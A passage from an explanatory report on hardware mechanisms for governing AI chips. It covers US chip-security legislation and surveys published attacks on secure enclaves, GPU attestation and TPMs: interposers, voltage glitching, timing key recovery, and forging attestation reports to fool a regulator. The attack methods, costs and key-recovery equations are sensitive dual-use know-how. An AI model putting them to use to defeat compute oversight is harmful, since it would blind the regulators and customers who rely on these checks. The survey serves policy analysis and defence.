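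New hardware would take years to take effect even if the engineering went well. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chipmakers would need one to four years to add flexHEG to all leading designs. Older chips would remain useful for frontier AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years. Adding the guarantee processor to existing servers, for instance by replacing the network card, could be faster, but an owner could disconnect the processor more easily.

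Treaty proposals rarely depend on the chip alone. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Three included firmware-based licensing and four included some form of on-chip verification, while seven included on-site inspectors.

### The Chip Security Act

The main US bill on the subject, the Chip Security Act, would require much less of the chip. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* (2025). The committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for every advanced AI chip exported. The mechanism has to make it possible to reliably verify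 whether anyone has illegally diverted the chip.

The definition of a chip security mechanism covers software, firmware, hardware and physical security, so the mechanism does not have to be in the chip. The definition's examples include "periodic on-site audits or inventories". The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) summarises the possible mechanisms as audits, legal attestations and location trackers. An attestation here is a company's assurance that it can account for its chips, not a report signed by a chip. The Commerce Department would choose among the options. Rehman, a blogger with no legal background, objects that "periodic" does not mean unannounced, so an owner could move incriminating equipment before the auditors came.

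In June 2026 Representative Bill Huizenga offered a somewhat different version as an amendment to the House's annual defence bill. The definition in Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) includes audits, company attestations and location checks that use a trusted landmark server, and it lets the department accept other methods. The amendment does not direct the department to require a kill switch, or any location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. Location checks under these terms would probably have to rely on the keys and secure boot that GPUs already have.

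Huizenga's amendment also orders a study of ways to prevent tampering. The department would have to examine how well each method works, what it would cost, whether it would slow the chip or introduce new weaknesses, and how much an attacker would have to spend to defeat it at scale. The first report would be due within two years of enactment, a year after the deadline for requiring the mechanisms. The department might therefore have to choose a mechanism before it knew how much an attack would cost.

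In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item that Senator Jim Banks's office posted, reported that the Senate would include the bill in its defence legislation, along with two other bills on chip exports. By late August all three were in the Senate's version, and conservative groups were urging House leaders to keep them, according to *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs* (Chalfant, 2026). Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that on December 3 Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time. Congress does not appear to have published the final text of the defence bill by then.

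Nvidia seems to have been more positive about location tracking in private than in public. Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, told *MIT Technology Review* in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the idea with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises the interview. Foster said the representatives had put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Even if Foster's account is accurate, it shows only that Nvidia thinks it can build the feature, which is easier than making it withstand an owner who wants to fool it.

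Foster also plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027. It would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs, and the licence would have to be verified before a chip could connect. That would be closer to Petrie's proposal, and the chip would have to protect its firmware, licence record and meter from its owner.

### Clipper and the AI chip proposals compared

Clipper depended on secrets that were the same in every chip. Under the AI chip proposals, each chip could have its own key and the design could be public, but many chips would still run the same firmware and trust the same signing keys.

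| System | What the chip hides | What chips share | Who holds the device | What one success yields | Can the design be public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipper | Skipjack, the family key and the chip's unit key | Skipjack and the family key | The phone's user | Opening one chip gives enough to build compatible phones that police cannot tap | No |
| Location check | The chip's attestation key | Firmware and the chipmaker's public key | A data-centre operator or a smuggler | A stolen key lets one chip report a false location; a firmware flaw could affect many | Yes |
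| Firmware licensing | Nothing, unless the regulator wants attestation | Firmware and the public keys of the chipmaker and regulator | A data-centre operator or a smuggler | A bypass gives unlimited use of one chip; a firmware flaw could free many | Yes |
| Compute metering | The key that signs the count | Counter design and firmware | A data-centre operator | One chip's work goes uncounted; a firmware flaw could hide a whole training run | Yes |
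| Guarantee processor | Signing and encryption keys, and the owner's data | Processor design, firmware and the keys that approve updates | A data-centre operator, possibly a state | A stolen key allows false claims in one device's name; a design flaw could affect all | Yes, and rival states would insist on it |

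## How have secure enclaves and GPU attestation been broken?

Several of the AI chip proposals would have a regulator rely on a report that a chip signs about itself. Server processors already sign such reports, and researchers have been forging them since 2018. The reports come from secure enclaves, the same kind of protection that Nvidia's confidential computing gives a GPU. Intel's SGX, on sale since 2015, protects a program or part of one. Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that a cloud company rents to a customer. All three encrypt protected data before the processor sends it to the memory chips.

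### Early attacks on SGX

In August 2018, two academic teams disclosed Foreshadow, an attack on Intel's secure enclaves. Intel processors of that time started calculating with data before they had finished checking whether the program had permission to read it. If the check failed, the processor discarded the result, but the calculation had already changed the cache, a small store of recently used data. An attacker could infer the secret by timing which addresses now loaded quickly. The researchers used this side channel to read data inside enclaves and to extract an attestation key, which let them sign reports for enclaves that did not exist.

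Plundervolt, from December 2019, was a fault injection attack that needed no extra equipment. Intel let the operating system lower the processor's voltage to save power. The researchers lowered it just far enough that multiplications and encryption steps inside an enclave occasionally gave wrong answers, then used those answers to calculate secret keys. Intel responded with an update that could lock the voltage control.

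Both attacks ran entirely in software, and Intel could respond to both with updates. Intel withdrew SGX from consumer processors in 2021, according to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, and by then enclaves were becoming a data-centre product. Cloud customers wanted to protect far more memory than laptop users did. *When Memory Lies*, the abstract of a talk on one of the later attacks, explains that chipmakers weakened their memory encryption so that it could cover these larger amounts.

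### Old data that still decrypts

One protection they gave up was freshness, the guarantee that data read from memory is the latest version. A server processor can decrypt an old copy of encrypted data but cannot tell that it is old, so an attacker who puts one back can make the processor act on outdated information without knowing the encryption key.

BadRAM did this in 2024 by giving one memory cell two addresses. Every memory module has a small configuration chip that reports the module's size to the processor. The researchers altered this chip to report double the true size. *AMD VM security tools can be bypassed* quotes their explanation that two different addresses then led to the same place. SEV-SNP keeps a table of which virtual machine owns each address, but the table did not show that the second address was a duplicate, so an attacker could use that address to copy and replace another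 machine's encrypted data. CyberInsider reports that this also defeated attestation, so a customer could not detect that someone had altered the virtual machine.

The equipment for BadRAM cost $10, according to SecurityWeek. The attacker normally needed to handle the memory module once, but software alone was enough for modules from some makers, who had left the configuration chip unlocked. AMD released firmware that checks the memory's configuration at startup. *Rogue Memory*, a page by BadRAM's discoverers, notes that TDX and the server version of SGX already made a similar check.

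The startup check did not stop Battering RAM, an attack that largely the same team presented in 2025. They built an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and the processor. It behaves like ordinary wiring during startup, so the server passes the check, and the attacker then switches it on to redirect memory addresses. KU Leuven, the Belgian university where part of the team works, says the interposer costs under 50 euros and the attacker needs only limited access to the server's motherboard. On Intel machines, the researchers could read and change data inside SGX enclaves. On AMD machines, they could again tamper with a protected virtual machine and pass attestation.

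Battering RAM worked only on DDR4, an older type of memory, because the newer DDR5 sends its commands in a different format. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes an interposer that works on DDR5 by making the memory discard selected writes without notifying the processor. The processor then reads the old contents as if they were new. The parts cost $159 per device in a batch of ten, excluding labour and development. Installing the interposer takes minutes, and the attack then runs in software.

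On TDX, the researchers used the interposer to attack the encrypted tables that translate a virtual machine's addresses into physical ones. Intel's firmware fills each new table with blank entries. The interposer dropped those writes, which left entries the attacker had prepared in place. The attacker's own virtual machine could then reach any address in the server's memory. In TDX's default mode, the researchers used this access to switch a victim's virtual machine into debug mode, with a 50% chance of success per attempt. They then copied its memory in readable form and restored the original data so the victim saw no change.

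TDX has an optional stronger mode that blocks this, but the other DDRop result, the one a regulator would care about, holds in both modes. The researchers started their own virtual machine and replaced its launch measurement, the hash of the software it started with, with the hash of a trusted program. Intel's firmware then signed a valid report containing the false hash. The attack didn't require extracting a key, so better key protection would not have prevented it.

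### Matching ciphertexts to values

WireTap and TEE.fail, the other two physical attacks of 2025, were passive: they recorded the traffic between processor and memory without changing it. They worked because Intel and AMD servers encrypt memory deterministically. The result depends only on the key, the address and the data:

ciphertext = E(key, address, data)

If the same data returns to the same address, the same ciphertext appears there again. Suppose a program uses two memory cells, A and B, and each can hold 0 or 1:

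| Step | Value in A | Ciphertext of A | Value in B | Ciphertext of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7F | 0 | C2 |
| 2 | 1 | 19 | 0 | C2 |
| 3 | 1 | 19 | 1 | 5E |
| 4 | 0 | 7F | 1 | 5E |

Someone watching the memory sees only the two ciphertext columns, but can tell that cell A held one value in steps 1 and 4 and a different value in steps 2 and 3. If they have watched the program handle known data and learned that 7F in cell A means 0, they can read A's contents as 0, 1, 1, 0 without learning the encryption key. They must learn what cell B's ciphertexts mean separately, because the address affects the ciphertext.

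A real processor encrypts blocks of 16 bytes, which can take 2¹²⁸ values, and nobody can compile a dictionary that long. If a block holds a whole random key, its ciphertext reveals only whether the key has changed. The attack works where a secret passes through memory in small pieces, and digital signatures offer such a place. In ECDSA, the signature scheme used in Intel's attestation, a signature consists of two numbers, r and s. The signer computes s from the message's hash h, the private key d and a fresh secret number k:

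s = (h + r × d) ÷ k (mod n)

Everything here is public except d and k, so anyone who learns k can find the private key:

d = (s × k − h) ÷ r (mod n)

The signing program processes k a few bits at a time, each time fetching an entry from a short table of precomputed values. If it took four bits at a time, the table would have 16 entries, and a 256-bit k would require 64 fetches. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes building a dictionary of the table's ciphertexts and matching each fetch to an entry. One signature was enough to recover an Intel key. The program took the same time whatever the key was, which is the standard defence against timing attacks but does not hide the ciphertexts.

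Encryption that mixed in a new number at every write would remove the pattern, since a later 0 in cell A might appear as E3 instead of 7F. But the processor would have to store and protect those numbers for every block. Intel's original SGX on personal computers did this for up to 512 MB of memory. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel dropped it to reach 1 TB on servers. Intel has told them that it cannot change the encryption in existing processors with an update.

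### WireTap and TEE.fail

A team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University disclosed WireTap, an attack on SGX in servers with DDR4 memory, on September 30, 2025. The interposer cost less than $1,000 in second-hand electronics, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, reports that the team extracted an attestation key in under 45 minutes. They used the key to join the test network of Secret Network, a blockchain that uses SGX to keep its data private, and received the secret seed that the network shares only with trusted machines.

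Four weeks later the team disclosed TEE.fail, which did the same on DDR5. Earlier research had estimated that equipment for watching a server's memory cost about $170,000. Chuang and colleagues spent under $1,000, using tweezers, simple soldering irons and outdated measuring instruments. An attacker also has to control the server's operating system. The researchers could watch only one of the memory's 16 channels, so they modified the operating system to put the data they wanted on that channel. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) repeats a press description of TEE.fail as a three-minute attack, but that presumably excludes the time needed to build the equipment and learn to use it.

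The team obtained the key that certifies all of an Intel server processor's SGX and TDX reports, from a machine that Intel's checks rated as fully up to date. They also recovered signing keys from a program inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's latest servers. A feature AMD had recently added hides ciphertexts from the software managing the virtual machines, but not from someone monitoring the memory bus.

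| Attack | Enclaves attacked | Memory type | Cost of parts | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (2024) | Mainly AMD SEV-SNP | DDR4 and DDR5 | $10 | Undetected changes to a protected virtual machine |
| Battering RAM (2025) | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR4 | $50 | Access to enclave data on Intel; false attestation on AMD |
| WireTap (2025) | Intel SGX | DDR4 | Under $1,000 | An SGX attestation key |
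| TEE.fail (2025) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR5 | Under $1,000 | Intel's certification key for one processor; a program's signing keys on AMD |
| DDRop (2026) | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | DDR5 | $159 | On TDX, a victim's data and a signed report with a false measurement |

### From an Intel key to an Nvidia GPU

Nvidia's confidential computing depends on the CPU as well as the GPU. The customer's program runs in a protected virtual machine on the CPU and sends work to the GPU over an encrypted link. Before trusting the system with data, the customer checks two signed reports, one about the virtual machine and one about the GPU. Intel or AMD certifies the key used to sign the first, and Nvidia certifies the key used to sign the second.

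Chuang and colleagues used the stolen Intel key to get past both checks. They created their own attestation key and certified it with the stolen one, as Intel's enclave would normally do. This let them sign a report describing a trusted virtual machine while running ordinary, unprotected software. A customer would normally trust that virtual machine to request the second report from the GPU attached to it. Because no trusted virtual machine was running, the researchers could instead pass on a report from an Nvidia GPU in a different computer. Both signatures were valid, but the customer's work ran where the operator could read it.

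The demonstration used two applications built with dstack, a toolkit for running software in TDX. One hosted programming notebooks and the other provided a chat interface for a language model. Both passed Nvidia's attestation even though no enclave protected them.

They used a genuine GPU report from the wrong machine. They did not extract a key from an Nvidia GPU, forge a GPU's signature, change its firmware or read the memory of a GPU running in confidential mode. An interposer of this kind would also be hard to use on an H100, because the H100's memory sits inside the same package as the processor and has no socket.

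TEE.fail would not have defeated a licence check in the GPU's own firmware or a location check that used the GPU's own key. But it would have fooled a regulator who wanted proof of what software had run on a GPU, for example to confirm the size of a training run. The regulator could make the attack harder by keeping a list of every GPU's identity and checking for any that appeared to be in two places at once.

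Borrowed attestation reports may be a wider problem. In July 2026 SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* summarised research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on attested TLS, a protocol that combines attestation with an encrypted internet connection. A customer could verify a legitimate server and still send data to a malicious one, because the protocol confirms what software a server is running but not which server the customer has reached. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this.

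### Attacks without touching the machine

Much of the 2026 research on AMD's enclaves needed no physical access. A security processor in the chip sets up the table that records the owner of each part of memory. *Mior (2026)* describes how software outside the protected virtual machine can change the routing of data within the chip, so that the security processor writes the table to a device the attacker controls. The setup appears to succeed, but the real table in memory is never filled in. The attacker can then read and change protected virtual machines or forge valid attestation reports.

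Mior followed two similar attacks published the same year. *Staleus (2026)* made the security processor and the main processor see different versions of the same memory, which gave the attacker full access to a virtual machine that had passed attestation. Tom's Hardware reports that Fabricked, which also attacked the chip's internal network, worked every time. In another attack, StackWarp, researchers took over protected virtual machines by manipulating the pointer a program uses to keep track of its place. The German research centre CISPA says StackWarp affects AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5 when two programs share a processor core.

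Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, report using software alone to extract the secret seed that serves as the root of trust in AMD's Milan server processors. AMD derives each attestation key from this seed and the firmware's version number, so a server running old firmware should be unable to sign as if it had the latest fixes. But anyone who has the seed can derive the key for any version, including versions the server has never run.

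These results weaken one defence of on-chip governance, that the physical attacks reached only memory outside the processor. AMD's security processor and its seed are on the same silicon as the rest of the processor, as a GPU's governance function would be. Interposers could not reach the seed there, but flaws in the surrounding design still exposed it.

### Attacks on GPUs

GPU attacks published in 2026 were less relevant to an owner trying to escape a rule. GPUThor used Rowhammer, a technique that reads some memory cells so rapidly that bits in neighbouring cells flip. The Hacker News' *New GPUThor Rowhammer Defeats ECC on NVIDIA RTX A6000* (2026) reports that it gave the attacker full control of the host computer, even with the GPU's error correction on. *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* (Amir, 2026) points out that Nvidia had spent a year recommending error correction as the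 defence. The A6000 is a workstation card with a different type of memory from the H100, and the owner of a computer already has full control of it. A more worrying possibility for a regulator is that an owner could flip bits in a meter or licence record kept in GPU memory, but this does not seem to have been tested with GPUThor.

*PAGE404 (2026)* examined Nvidia's GH200, which combines a CPU and a GPU and can divide the GPU among several customers. The supposedly isolated portions share hardware for moving data between the two processors, and one customer could exploit this against another. Reviewers welcomed the study as apparently the first security analysis of the chip's isolation, but wanted a stronger attack, such as recovering a language model's inputs or outputs.

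In October 2026 the security company Eclypsium remotely altered AI models on an Nvidia platform by changing their weights, the numbers that determine how a model responds. One altered model advised a patient with chest pain to stay at home. According to the Taiwanese news report *AI硬體漏洞恐操控聊天機器人 報告示警危險回覆影響國安* (何, 2026), the attack took less than a minute and users would not notice it. An Nvidia spokesperson replied that strong controls on memory access block such attacks. Changing a model's weights is also easier than changing signed firmware that would enforce a rule.

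No published attack appears to have extracted an H100's attestation key or made the chip accept unsigned firmware. This is limited evidence of security because outsiders can inspect so little of the design. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) found that the driver module in the operating system was the system's only open-source component. The researchers tested what they could, reported several weaknesses to Nvidia, and had to speculate about how other parts worked. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, still list proprietary components and undocumented functions among the obstacles to studying it. Researchers have had much longer to examine Intel's and AMD's enclaves.

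### The chipmakers' threat models

A threat model defines which attackers a product is meant to stop. Intel said in its notice *TEE.fail* (2025) that the TEE.fail research does not change its position that such physical attacks are out of scope for its threat model. AMD took the same view of the attack in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and said it planned no fix. It had already declined to fix Battering RAM for the same reason in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. Nvidia also does not claim to stop sophisticated physical tampering.

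AMD excludes some software attacks from its threat model as well as physical ones. TDXRay, a set of side channels against Intel's TDX, lets the software managing a server trace which parts of memory a protected virtual machine uses. AMD's response, also titled *TDXRay*, classed all the techniques as known behaviour outside SEV-SNP's threat model and advised software developers to write code that does not leak secrets this way. An owner trying to defeat a governance function could use side channels as freely as physical attacks.

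A chipmaker can still fix a vulnerability that its threat model excludes. In August 2026 AMD published *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026), about a physical attack that could let someone run their own code on the security processor. AMD said the attack was outside its threat model, but it had released fixes for several generations of server processors. It could do so because the fault was in firmware, whereas the memory encryption that TEE.fail exploited is built into the silicon.

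Excluding physical attacks is defensible when the operator is a large cloud company, which would lose customers if it were caught wiring interposers into their servers. De Meulemeester and colleagues suggest that an attacker might get access by using a rogue technician, tampering with a server in transit, or acting through a government that compels access. Each of these routes takes some effort or authority, but the owner of an AI server under a mandate already has physical access, and the $159 interposer costs very little compared with the server.

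Blockchain networks are probably the closest parallel to a mandate, because strangers run the machines and can profit by cheating. BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum system, uses TDX to stop operators from exploiting users' pending transactions. Chuang and colleagues showed that a malicious operator could extract BuilderNet's secrets and trade ahead of users undetected. The WireTap team had already advised such networks to stop accepting machines solely because they could produce a valid report.

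Some networks have since started requiring evidence that a server is in a trusted cloud company's data centre, or accepting only listed processors known to be in secure places. A regulator could do the same for chips held by a cloud company it trusts, but not for chips in a smuggler's warehouse or a rival state's data centre, where the only people who could vouch for the site are the ones the regulator wants to check.

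## How have TPMs been broken?

A Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security processor that records which software a computer starts and restricts the use of keys based on that record. Windows 11 requires one, and many servers have one. In an AI server, a TPM could give a regulator evidence about the software on the main processor (CPU). The CPU sends work to the GPUs and would run any monitoring program that doesn't run on the GPUs themselves.

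### How measured boot works

Secure boot stops a computer when a signature check fails. Measured boot lets the computer continue but keeps a record. As in Caliptra, each stage hashes the next one, but it sends the hash, called a measurement, to the TPM. The TPM then updates a register:

new value = hash(old value, measurement)

Software cannot write to this register directly. It starts at zero and returns to zero only when the TPM resets.

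Real registers usually hold 256 bits, but two-digit numbers can show the principle. Suppose the hash is the last two digits of 7 × old value + measurement, and someone alters the bootloader so that its measurement changes from 45 to 46:

| Stage | Approved measurement | Register | Measurement after the change | Register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Bootloader | 45 | 29 | 46 | 30 |
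| Operating system | 83 | 86 | 83 | 93 |

The operating system is the same in both cases, but the register ends at 93 instead of 86. The altered bootloader cannot prevent this, because the firmware measured it before it ran. With this toy hash, the bootloader could send an extra measurement of 35 to bring the value back to 86, but nobody knows how to find such a number for a real hash.

The TPM can use the register's final value to seal a key, which means releasing the key only if the register holds the expected value. Microsoft's BitLocker disk encryption does this by default, so a laptop unlocks its own disk when Windows starts normally but not when a thief starts other software. The TPM can also sign the register's value for a remote verifier. *TPMSpy* (Lacko and Švenda, 2026) explains that the verifier also needs a log of the individual measurements. The verifier checks that the signature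 comes from a genuine TPM, compares the log with known software, and recalculates the register's value from the log.

These checks work only if a computer that hasn't been tampered with produces predictable measurements. Lacko and Švenda examined Linux systems from 2020 to 2025 and found that the systems differed widely in what they measured. Some measured their startup services inconsistently, which prevented reliable attestation. A regulator relying on such a system might accuse an honest owner.

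### Discrete and firmware TPMs

A discrete TPM is a separate chip on the motherboard, connected to the CPU by wires called a bus. It usually has some physical protection and a security certificate. A firmware TPM is a program that runs on a small security processor inside the CPU or its chipset. AMD and Intel both supply one, which saves computer makers the cost of a separate chip. But a firmware TPM is only as secure as the processor it runs on, and it stores its permanent records, encrypted, on a separate flash memory chip on the motherboard.

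### Attacks on the bus

When BitLocker retrieves the disk key from a discrete TPM, the key normally crosses the bus unencrypted. In February 2024 the security researcher Thomas Roth read a key from a Lenovo laptop this way in 43 seconds. The device he built cost less than $10, according to Tom's Hardware's *BitLocker encryption broken in 43 seconds with sub-$10 Raspberry Pi Pico*. Hackaday's *Beating BitLocker in 43 seconds* (2024) notes that the laptop was ten years old and had an unused connector position that made the bus easy to reach. Dewaele and Oberson's *TPM sniffing* (2021) had already reproduced an earlier researcher's version of the attack. The attack also works on newer machines. NVISO's *Wake up and smell the BitLocker keys* (2024) demonstrated it on a Dell laptop running Windows 11, which NVISO considered representative of most corporate laptops with discrete TPMs.

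Bus sniffing is a serious problem for the victim of a laptop theft, but it does little to help an owner escape a mandate. The owner can already read the disk, and the key that signs boot reports never crosses the bus.

Another attack on discrete TPMs would be much more useful to the owner. In 2004 Bernhard Kauer discovered that some TPMs could be reset while the computer kept running. Werling, Zahin and Seifert (2025), in *Not Discrete Enough*, showed that this still works on a laptop and a desktop with TPMs that follow the current standard. They started their own copy of Linux and reset the TPM, which returned its registers to zero. They then sent it the measurements a normal Windows startup would have produced, and the TPM released the disk key. This took under ten minutes of physical access on each machine and at most $5 of equipment.

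Encrypting the bus would not prevent this, because the attacker's own software can set up an encrypted session with the TPM. Requiring a PIN as well would stop a thief, but an owner evading a mandate knows the PIN. A better defence is to design the computer so that the TPM cannot reset unless the rest of the computer does too. Werling and colleagues acknowledge that some computers may already work this way.

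### Tarnovsky opens an Infineon chip

Christopher Tarnovsky, a former US Army security specialist, showed in February 2010 that an attacker could get inside a discrete TPM. He dissolved the packaging of an Infineon chip in acid and found a fine wire mesh covering the circuits. Breaking the mesh would have disabled the chip, so he used a focused ion beam workstation to reroute its wires around the spots where he wanted to make holes. He then put a tiny needle through one of the holes and placed it on the wires leading to the processing core. *Deconstructing a 'Secure' Processor* (Tarnovsky, 2010) explains that although the chip encrypted its memory, the instructions had to be readable by the time they reached the core.

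Tarnovsky's project took six months. Redmond Magazine's *Black Hat* (2010) reports that the reverse engineering would have cost about $200,000 commercially, but that he could then extract the data from another chip in six or seven hours. He said he could reach all the keys and secrets on the chip, although he still had unanswered questions about how it worked.

Infineon replied that the risk was manageable because "you are just attacking one computer", according to CBS News' *PC Security Chip Hacked*. This is a reasonable answer for a laptop owner, and it partly applies to a mandate too. At six and a half hours per chip, one workstation would take more than seven years to open the TPMs of 10,000 servers. But the owner may not need to open them all, because one extracted attestation key could sign reports for many servers unless the regulator checked for reuse.

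### TPM-FAIL times the signatures

Attackers can use a timing leak to recover a TPM's signing key without special equipment. *TPM-FAIL* (Moghimi, Sunar and colleagues, 2019) measured how long TPMs took to produce ECDSA signatures. As in TEE.fail, the weak point was k, a secret number that reveals the private key if it leaks. Intel's firmware TPM processed k four bits at a time and skipped leading groups of zeros, so signing was faster when k started with four zeros.

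One signature in 16 is faster, and each faster signature reveals four bits of information. The private key has 256 bits, so an attacker needs at least 256 ÷ 4 = 64 faster signatures. Moghimi and colleagues had a 92% chance of success with 78. To get that many, they had to collect about 78 × 16 = 1,248 signatures in all, which took less than four minutes on one desktop computer.

The researchers also extracted a key from a discrete TPM made by STMicroelectronics, using fewer than 40,000 signatures, even though the chip's certification covered timing attacks. The attack on Intel's TPM even worked over a local network, where they recovered a server's key by timing 45,000 connections to it.

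The same leak affected ECSchnorr, another type of signature. The researchers found it by timing the command that makes a TPM sign its boot registers, and in a minute and a half they collected enough signatures to recover a key. An owner with the key that signs boot reports could sign any register value. Intel fixed its TPM with a firmware update in November 2019, and STMicroelectronics produced a corrected version that resisted the attack. An earlier flaw in Infineon's TPMs, called ROCA, let attackers calculate some private keys from the public ones without timing anything.

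### faulTPM extracts everything

AMD's security processor starts before the rest of the CPU and checks that the firmware on the flash chip carries a valid AMD signature. In *faulTPM*, Jacob, Werling and colleagues (2023) briefly lowered the voltage during one of these checks, which made the processor accept their own key in place of AMD's. It then ran their code, which extracted a secret unique to that CPU. They used this secret to derive the keys that protect the TPM's records on the flash chip.

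The equipment cost just under $200, more than half of it for test probes. With practice, the team needed two to three hours for a new computer. After that they could return to the same computer, copy its flash chip and decrypt the latest records in about 15 minutes.

The team could then read everything the TPM had stored or sealed, even if a PIN or register value was supposed to protect it. Someone sniffing a bus sees only the keys that a TPM releases, whereas this attack also exposes keys that should never leave it. The team tested three computers with two generations of AMD processors. AMD cannot fully repair those processors because preventing the fault requires changes to the hardware or the boot ROM.

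### Restoring old records

An attacker can roll back a firmware TPM's records without decrypting them. For example, the TPM stores a count of wrong PIN guesses so that it can start imposing delays after 32. If an attacker copies the flash chip's contents, makes some guesses and then restores the copy, the count returns to its earlier value.

Some computers guard against this with a counter in the flash chip that should only go up. If the counter is ahead of the TPM's records, the records must be old. In *Hello Again*, the first practical security study of these counters in PCs, Werling, Prein and colleagues (2026) found two ways around them. On an AMD laptop, they put a small circuit board between the CPU and the flash chip and blocked the commands that raise the counter, which worked because the CPU never checked whether the counter had gone up. On an Intel laptop with a Winbond flash chip,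 they used a voltage glitch to extract the key that authenticates the counter's replies, so they could forge them. Two AMD desktops had no such counter and accepted the old records.

On the Intel laptop, the team could try about 34 BitLocker PINs a minute. At that rate, trying all one million six-digit PINs would take 20 days, compared with 19 years if the TPM allowed one guess every ten minutes. The microcontroller that ran the attack cost about $5. None of the companies has committed to fixing the underlying faults, though Werling and colleagues think AMD could correct the unchecked counter with a firmware update.

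A PIN limit would be of little use in a mandate, but the record of used licences in Petrie's design would be vulnerable to the same attack if an AI chip stored it on an external flash chip with a faulty counter.

### What moving the TPM into the processor changed

Putting the TPM inside the processor removed the exposed wires that carried keys and measurements, and made it much harder to reset the TPM on its own. But the TPM now depended on a security processor that attackers could take over with a voltage glitch, and its records had to travel to the flash chip over another exposed bus.

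| Attack | Type of TPM | Equipment | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tarnovsky (2010) | Discrete | Ion beam workstation; about $200,000 for the whole project | Six months, then 6–7 hours per chip | The chip's code and, by his account, all its keys |
| TPM-FAIL (2019) | Both | An ordinary computer | Under four minutes on Intel's TPM | Signing keys |
| faulTPM (2023) | Firmware | Under $200 | 2–3 hours per new computer | Everything the TPM stored |
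| Bus sniffing (2024) | Discrete | Under $10 | 43 seconds | A disk key |
| Reset and replay (2025) | Discrete | $5 or less | Under 10 minutes | False boot measurements |
| Hello Again (2026) | Firmware | A $5 microcontroller on a custom board | Up to 20 days for a six-digit PIN | PIN guesses without the usual delays |

Three of these attacks (faulTPM, reset and replay, and Hello Again) came from researchers at the Technical University of Berlin, whose advice has changed. In 2023 Jacob and colleagues recommended discrete TPMs for most purposes, on the grounds that nobody had extracted the full contents of one. Tarnovsky's work casts some doubt on that position. Two years later Werling, Zahin and Seifert judged firmware TPMs superior. Both positions are defensible, because the first paper was mainly concerned with keeping keys secret and the second with preventing false measurements, but a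 regulator would need a TPM that did both.

### Shared code

TPMs from different manufacturers can also share a flaw, because manufacturers can build on reference code published by the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body behind the TPM standard. CERT/CC's *TCG TPM 2.0 reference code found vulnerable to information leakage* (August 2026) disclosed two flaws in that code. One could let an attacker trick a certificate authority into certifying a false TPM key. The attacker could then sign boot reports that appeared to come from a genuine TPM. The attack requires privileged access to the TPM, which would stop most outsiders but not the computer's owner.

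AMD and Intel were affected, and CERT/CC lists Nvidia's status as unknown. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* covers dozens of product lines, including two series of EPYC server processors. AMD began sending fixes to computer makers in May, three months before the disclosure. It had also dealt with a flaw that could let an attacker read data stored in TPMs built on the same code. AMD's *TPM Reference Implementation* describes that flaw, which was assigned an identifier in 2025.

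### A false measurement in an AI server

Suppose a regulator requires an AI company to run an approved program on every server's CPU to record the size of its training runs. The company alters the program to report half the true figure. Measured boot should reveal this, because the altered program has a different hash, which changes the register's final value.

But if the server has a discrete TPM that can be reset separately, the company can start the altered program, reset the TPM and send it the approved measurements. The TPM then signs a report that passes all the regulator's checks, because the signature is genuine and the log lists only approved software and matches the register. Looking for duplicate identities would not help the regulator, because the company has not stolen a key. DDRop produced the same kind of false report from Intel's TDX enclaves.

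None of these teams tested an AI server. Like TEE.fail, the attack would not defeat a licence or location check in the GPU's own firmware, and the company would have to repeat it whenever a server restarted. But if it took ten minutes per server, as it did on the Berlin team's computers, attacking 10,000 servers once would take about 1,700 hours, which is less than a year's work for one technician.

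## How have owners defeated game consoles, DRM and GPU limits?

Game consoles have a longer record of attacks by their owners than TPMs or enclaves do. A console maker often sells the machine at a loss and earns the money back on games. Huang's slides for a 2002 talk, *Keeping Secrets In Hardware*, put Microsoft's loss on the first Xbox at $100 to $200 per console, which took about 20 game sales to recover. The console therefore has to refuse any program its maker has not approved. This blocks pirated games, but also Linux and programs that owners write themselves.

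### The first Xbox

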